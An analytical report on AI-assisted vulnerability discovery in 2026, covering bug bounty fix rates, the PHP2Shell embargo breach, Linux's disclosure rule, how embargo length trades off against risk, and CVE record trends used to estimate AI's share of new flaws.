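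Accurate reports can create more work for maintainers than false ones. A maintainer can often dismiss an invented flaw in minutes, but a real one needs a fix, a test and a release, even if it is minor.

Two bug bounty programmes have tried to keep out bad reports by requiring proof with each report. Google changed the rules of its open-source software programme in March 2026, and GitHub announced stricter standards for its own programme in May. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of the effect, so they rate the evidence that this works as weak.

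Requiring reports to include a proof that can be run makes sense because it moves work from the maintainer to the finder. Running a proof usually takes less time than working out whether a written description is correct. But some real flaws are hard to prove. A strict proof rule would have excluded 47 of the 104 findings in Android apps that Wang and Zhou judged to be real.

Lbath and colleagues recommend that bounty programmes and other funders pay more for review, patches and backports (fixes adapted for older versions) than for further discoveries. They list HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, among the sources reporting that flaws are being found faster than they can be fixed.

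### How often a report leads to a fix

Lbath and colleagues collected fix rates for several programmes and grouped the programmes by how their reports reach the code's owners. "Curated" programmes send a limited number of selected reports, while "bulk" programmes send large numbers to outside maintainers.

| Programme | Kind of report | Date or period | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Curated | 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 (93%) |
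| Big Sleep | Curated | October 2026 | 87 | 82 (94%) |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | February 2026 | 62 | 36 (58%) |
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the project's own workflow | 2021, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 (71%) |
| syzbot | Bulk | 2019 to 2023, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 (26%) |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 (24%) |
| Anthropic, after outside review | Bulk | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 (25%) |
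| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 (5%) |

Anthropic's dashboard counts nine fewer reports as reviewed and nine more as direct, which barely changes the percentages. XBOW's 12% on HackerOne also belongs to the bulk group.

The pattern may well arise partly because maintainers fix selected reports and neglect bulk ones, but the programmes also differ in other ways that could produce it.

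The age of the reports is probably the most important difference. Suppose two programmes send equally good reports, and maintainers fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. The fix rate would be 29% for a programme whose reports are all 30 days old and above 98% for one whose reports are all a year old. Big Sleep's reports go back to 2024. Anthropic launched OSS Scanner less than four weeks before the November count, so maintainers had had little time to fix any flaws it had reported.

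How quickly a flaw is fixed depends partly on its severity and on the project that receives the report. Anthropic prioritizes high and critical flaws when it chooses findings for outside review, and maintainers would probably fix those first no matter who had checked them. A busy project with paid developers can release a fix quickly, while a volunteer may not look at the report for months.

Some of the directly sent reports are false and will never lead to a fix, but this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if half of them were false, the fix rate for the real ones would be only about 10%, compared with 25% for the reviewed reports.

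The counts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed if a patch appears after its report, even if someone else's report prompted the patch. The figures for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot cover the first 90 days after a report, while those for most other programmes are running totals.

The fix rate for bulk reports was already low before language models were used to find flaws, at 26% for syzbot, an automatic service that fuzzes the Linux kernel. Proposed patches may help, but they do not remove the backlog. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches that Patch the Planet submitted, yet they had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported.

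Anthropic could measure the effect of review by sending a randomly chosen half of one set of findings to outside reviewers, reporting both halves on the same day and comparing the fixes after 90 days.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Nearly 70% of all websites use the programming language PHP, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). In October 2026, researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, known as PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to take over a web server without a password. An OpenAI model helped find one of them.

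Lbath and colleagues report that three parties had reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that another party would find a given flaw in that time is about 0.7%. This single case cannot establish a new rate, because it is used as an example only because the reports collided. But it shows that a 90-day embargo can be much too long for an important flaw.

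Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that at least a small team of PHP's maintainers knew about the problem well before it became public.

#### How the embargo failed

Attackers first tried to use the PHP2Shell flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Several security companies saw such attempts, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*.

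These attempts do not prove that the attackers found the flaws independently, since somebody might have leaked them. Syed and Khan add that Amazon's cloud division, which saw some of the attempts, was unsure whether they would have worked on real systems. They also find no basis for saying that the attackers used AI.

The embargo broke in at least two other ways. A forum user revealed the news without knowing about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, released fixes before the agreed time. An early fix can reveal a flaw because anyone can compare the new code with the old. In Greeter's case, the added line would show that a length check had been missing.

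Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified releasing a fix before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports are unconvincing and that the decision was wrong. They disagree about how much evidence should end an embargo. Waiting leaves customers exposed if attackers already have the flaw, but if the reports are mistaken, an early fix reveals it to attackers before most users can protect themselves.

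#### What happened after publication

When the patches came out on 21 October, officials in countries including the United States and Japan told website owners to install them or consider taking their sites offline. Wikipedia took some services down until it had patched its systems. One advantage of publishing a flaw is that people can take such precautions.

*The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes a surge in attempted exploits as details leaked. These attempts did not necessarily lead to many break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that early evidence confirmed exploitation but not mass attacks. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that by 28 October, attackers had aimed at targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and reached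 a network with links to the US government.

Syed and Khan propose a system for coordinating such cases. A person's approval to share or publish a flaw would cover only one version of the evidence, one text and one list of recipients, and would lapse if any of these changed. In a test with 675 invented cases, the software accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. The test shows that the software follows its rules, but Syed and Khan do not claim that it would have prevented the early attacks on PHP.

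### The Linux rule

Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as public, according to Lbath and colleagues. This goes further than shortening the disclosure deadline, because it in effect removes the embargo for these bugs.

The rule exists because if one person's model can find a flaw, another person's model probably can too. Secrecy then mainly keeps the information from users and from developers who could help fix the flaw. Public discussion can also reduce duplicate reports, because finders can see what others have already sent.

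However, the rule depends on how somebody found the flaw, which is a poor guide to whether others will find it. A flaw that a person found by reading the code may be just as easy for a model to find. The rule also gives finders who want an embargo a reason to hide their use of AI. And it treats all models alike, although a flaw that only an unreleased model can find may be safe to keep secret for longer than one that a free model can find.

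The rule can also conflict with a laboratory's usual practice. OpenAI keeps its reports private by default, but its policy is also to generally follow the recipient's procedures, which for Linux now favour openness.

In October 2026, Stenberg proposed a narrower exception for curl: handling minor flaws in the open. That would save the work of keeping many minor flaws secret and leave time to fix the serious ones privately. By contrast, Anthropic's new policy gives serious flaws the shorter deadline because the company is more concerned about attackers finding them.

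### Whether embargoes should be shorter

Anthropic argues that older disclosure policies assumed people wrote fixes at human speed and others were unlikely to find the same flaw, and that "neither assumption holds today". It concludes that a long embargo gives attackers time to find the flaw themselves, while models can help maintainers finish fixes sooner.

The main objection to publishing a flaw at a deadline is that this informs every attacker, including those who would never have found it. Suppose Greeter's maintainer would normally release a fix on day 60. If a 30-day deadline makes the maintainer finish by day 30, users are safe a month earlier. If not, attackers can read about the flaw for a month before a fix exists.

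A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the chance that the maintainer meets the shorter deadline, and *r* the chance that attackers already know the flaw by day 30. The shorter deadline helps when the maintainer hurries and attackers know the flaw, with probability *qr*. It does harm when the maintainer is late and attackers did not know, with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). If a month of exposure is equally bad in both cases, the shorter deadline is better when:

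*qr* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *q* + *r* > 1

So if there is a 20% chance that attackers already know about a flaw, the shorter deadline is worthwhile only if more than 80% of maintainers would meet it. The model is crude. Publication may be more harmful than in the model, because it informs many attackers at once, or less harmful, because users can take precautions, as Wikipedia did.

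There are no good figures on how many maintainers would miss a 30-day deadline, but the serious flaws that Anthropic was still holding after 90 days suggest that some will. Vendors that receive reports from the Zero Day Initiative typically take more than three months to release a fix, although they may be slow partly because they have 120 days. Chrome's developers often fix flaws reported by outsiders in a few weeks. A short deadline therefore seems more reasonable for a well-staffed browser team than for a volunteer who maintains a library alone.

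Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure on maintainers and offers patches, extensions and an agreed pace. Rushing may also make fixes worse. About 7% of the fixes in Li and Paxson's study were incomplete, even without a 30-day deadline for every serious flaw.

A shorter embargo also doesn't make users install fixes any faster. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which a patch for ordinary office software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. In demonstrations, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser flaws within hours of receiving the public patches. Anthropic's 30-day wait before publishing technical details therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can work out the flaw from the patch.

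## What public vulnerability records show about AI's share

The number of new CVE records more than doubled in 2026, and many people in the industry credit AI for much of the rise. CVE records cover far more software and finders than the searches that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish. But they were not designed to show how a flaw was found, so they are much better evidence of a change than of its cause.

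### What a record contains about the finder

A CVE record can credit whoever found the flaw, but Lbath and colleagues found that only 43% of the records from 2026 name a finder. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) points out that there is also no standard tag for AI.

A vulnerability record may credit a person without mentioning the model they used. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes the researcher Naveen Sunkavally on a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. Sunkavally gave Claude a couple of basic prompts and a running copy of the software to check its findings against, and described the result as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". A record that credited only Sunkavally would be accurate, but by his estimate it would leave out most of the work.

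Many flaws found by AI have no public record. Cloud providers often fix such flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number, according to Markovic. Other flaws take a long time to appear in the records. Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings by July, but Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, could match only 126 published records to them. Many of the findings were still waiting for review or a fix.

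Lbath and colleagues counted vulnerability records for which a system based on a language model, or its operator, appears in the record's credit or in a list published by a laboratory or vendor. They found 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 from January to October 2026, with the 2026 records making up between 2.4% and 2.8% of each quarter's total. Garrity merged two other lists and counted 1,061 flaws by the middle of that year.

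Lbath and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. It may include a few flaws that an AI company's staff found by hand, but it probably misses many more that were found with AI. The labelled records come from only a few dozen organisations each quarter, so they may reflect who mentions AI more than who uses it.

Records labelled as AI-assisted account for little of the rise. They increased by about 2,000, while the total for January to October increased by about 50,000. For AI to have contributed to half of the increase, there would have to be about ten unlabelled AI-assisted records for every labelled one. That is quite possible, since most records list no finder, but the credits are not enough to confirm it.

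### More records, and more severe ones

The CVE Program published 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, raised its forecast for the whole year to about 66,000 records, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026). The total had passed that forecast by the end of September.

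Lbath and colleagues found increases in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest issuers (the organisations that assign CVE numbers). However, six issuers produced two thirds of the rise: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Oracle fixed a record 1,449 flaws in its July update. At GitHub, which issues numbers for many open-source projects, no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume, so the rise there did not come from one prolific reporter, although many reporters could have used the same AI model.

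Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never rose more than 1.3 times in a year. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose only 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues infer that vendors and projects have gained most from AI discovery so far, because they always had access to their own code but the number of records they issued changed only recently.

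The flaws also became more severe. The share rated High or Critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. To check whether a different mix of issuers could explain this, the group held the mix at its 2025 level. The adjusted share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the latest period. The share was already rising by about four points a year before 2026, so AI could at most explain why it rose faster that year.

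Records that name an AI system were about as likely to be rated High or Critical as other records from the same issuers. Either AI also helped find many of the flaws whose records don't name it, or it had little to do with the change in severity.

### Google's comparison of AI finds with other flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a different result in September 2026. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing both the pace of discovery and the types of flaws found. Its data on disclosures and attacks run from January 2025 to August 2026. The researchers compared the flaws disclosed in 2026 that they considered likely AI discoveries with all others disclosed that year, using their own risk ratings instead of the usual severity scores.

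| | Likely found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Let an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |

The high-risk figures come from a Russian news report, *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026). The two groups differ mainly in their shares of low- and medium-risk flaws. Their high-risk shares are almost equal, and the one-point gap could be due to chance if the AI group is small. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) doesn't give the size of the AI group or the evidence used to classify a flaw as AI-found.

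Google's researchers attribute much of the difference to people often pointing the agents at critical infrastructure, and the results of Lbath and colleagues support this explanation. AI finds looked more serious when Google compared them with flaws in all other software, but the difference disappeared when Lbath and colleagues compared them with other flaws from the same issuers. The two teams used different ratings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI finds are more serious mainly because people use AI to search more important software.

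There is also little sign that attackers prefer AI-attributed flaws. Of the 1,061 on Garrity's merged lists, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in that period. Google cites one flaw, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, that attackers were using within four days of disclosure. An agent called Hacktron AI had found it autonomously.

### Older flaws and newer finders

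A change in paperwork less easily explains the age of the flaws. Lbath and colleagues measured age from the release that introduced a flaw to its fix. From July to October 2026, people reported High or Critical flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025, across the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases.

Most of this increase followed the overall rise in records. The share of old flaws among those with a known age is more informative, and it rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The group could date most of the kernel's flaws but only 2% to 3% of the others, so the result may not hold for software in general.

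The records credited 10,326 distinct finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders, whom no earlier record since 2018 had credited, received 70% of the credits. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, reaching 51%.

This is consistent with AI making the work possible for beginners, such as the CyberScoop reporter who found a WordPress flaw with two chatbots. But a finder named for the first time may also be an experienced engineer who spent years finding flaws for an employer that never named its staff, or who previously appeared under another name.

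### Time to fix and time to attack

Two other measurements, both of how long fixes take, changed little. Lbath and colleagues found that in a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, the median time vendors took to release a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. At Chrome, the median time to fix a bug reported by an outsider was 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Chrome fixed bugs faster, in 16 to 26 days, when the report named an AI system.

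These medians could hide a growing backlog. The Zero Day Initiative figure counts a flaw only once the vendor has fixed it, so it leaves out any that have waited a year without a fix. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so they show whether other work has slowed vendors down, but not how vendors handle AI reports. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

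To measure attacks, the group used a catalogue from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of flaws that reliable evidence shows attackers have exploited. Two other published measures seem to contradict the result. Garrity used VulnCheck's larger list of exploited flaws, and *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites an estimate by Google's security company Mandiant.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
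|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues: median from CVE record to CISA listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in each year from 2022 to 2025 | 2 to 5 days (records up to mid-July 2026) |
| Garrity: median from CVE record to known exploitation, for flaws of any age | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Mandiant: mean from patch to first observed attack | 63 days (2018 and 2019), 5 days (2023) | −7 days (2025) |

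Garrity's figure could drop even if attackers became no faster, because a jump in the number of new flaws means that a larger share of the flaws available to attack are recent, which lowers the median. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of being recorded, almost the same number as in earlier periods. Mandiant's negative figure means that the average attack came before the patch. Most of the drop in this figure came before 2024, when AI systems were not yet finding flaws in real software.

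Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). Google's researchers think AI may be helping attackers turn published patches into exploits. Even so, the number of exploited flaws grew more slowly than the number of vulnerability records. The CISA figures stop in mid-July, before the months with the most new records, so they would not show a change in the autumn.

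### From the trends to a cause

The argument that AI caused the rise runs roughly as follows:

1. By 2026, AI systems could find old, severe flaws in code that people and fuzzers had examined for years.
2. Several of the organisations whose records rose most, including Microsoft and Mozilla, say they were searching their code with such systems.
3. In the same year, vendors' own records grew far faster than before, and old, severe flaws made up a larger share.
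4. AI is therefore probably a major cause.

The argument is only as good as the case against other explanations. Each of them predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds more flaws | More records at many issuers, more old flaws in well-tested code and a growing share of AI credits | The first two happened. The share of AI credits rose from 2025 to 2026 but then stayed flat |
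| Issuers changed their reporting practice | Jumps at a few issuers, with little change in the age of the flaws | Six issuers produced most of the rise, but old flaws gained share |
| New issuers joined | Little change at established issuers | Most of the largest issuers published more |
| More people are looking | More finders, with outsiders' reports growing at least as fast as vendors' own | There were more finders, but vendors' own records grew faster |

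Reporting practices affect the number of records. Antipov notes that some open-source projects assign CVE numbers automatically, which can inflate the totals. About 5,000 records from January to August mention the Linux kernel, and Google knew of no zero-day attack on any of those flaws. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found 46% more records than FIRST had forecast for January to April and attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their output. But Gamblin's data end in April, before most of the rise. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), FIRST's June update named both AI and changes in reporting as causes.

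A change in reporting doesn't readily explain why so many more of the flaws were old. A vendor that began to publish flaws it used to fix quietly would issue more records, but those flaws would not obviously be older. The rise in age also counts against the idea that developers, or their AI tools, are simply writing worse code, since flaws in new code are recent.

Of the explanations for the rise in vulnerability records, growth in the number of people searching is the hardest to separate from AI. If a person takes up the work because a model made it feasible, or a vendor goes from running a few searches a year to paying for thousands, both explanations apply. Such cases count as effects of AI if the question is whether the rise would have happened without it, but not if the question is how much better a model searches than a person with the same time and money.

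AI has therefore probably caused a substantial part of the rise, but nobody can yet say how much. A survey could narrow this down. If researchers asked the finders of 400 randomly chosen records from 2026 whether they had used AI, and all of them answered truthfully, the researchers could estimate the share of flaws found with AI to within about five percentage points.

### Why records don't reveal how much the AI did

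Suppose four people each find Greeter's missing length check. One reads the code without help. Another runs a fuzzer with a fuzz target that a model wrote. The third asks a model which of an analyser's warnings are real, and the fourth leaves an agent to search the program unattended. All four could produce the same CVE record, with the same description, the same severity score and a person's name in the credit, and each would add one to the total.

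A credit to an AI system is hardly more informative. "Found with Claude" could describe a model that sorted warnings or an agent that searched on its own. Google can call the BeyondTrust discovery autonomous because it knows something about how Hacktron AI works, which a reader couldn't learn from the agent's name alone.

The trends also don't show whether AI searched autonomously or helped people with particular stages. A vendor could triple its output by having agents search all its code unattended, or by giving its engineers a model that writes fuzz targets and drafts patches. Many of the new finders may have asked a chatbot for advice at every step, while others may have let an agent work on its own.

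Lbath and colleagues recommend that records name the tool that found a flaw. This would help measure how often people use AI, but the same tool can work at several levels of autonomy. Placing a finding on the A-scale would also require the record to state who chose the target and what people did during the search.
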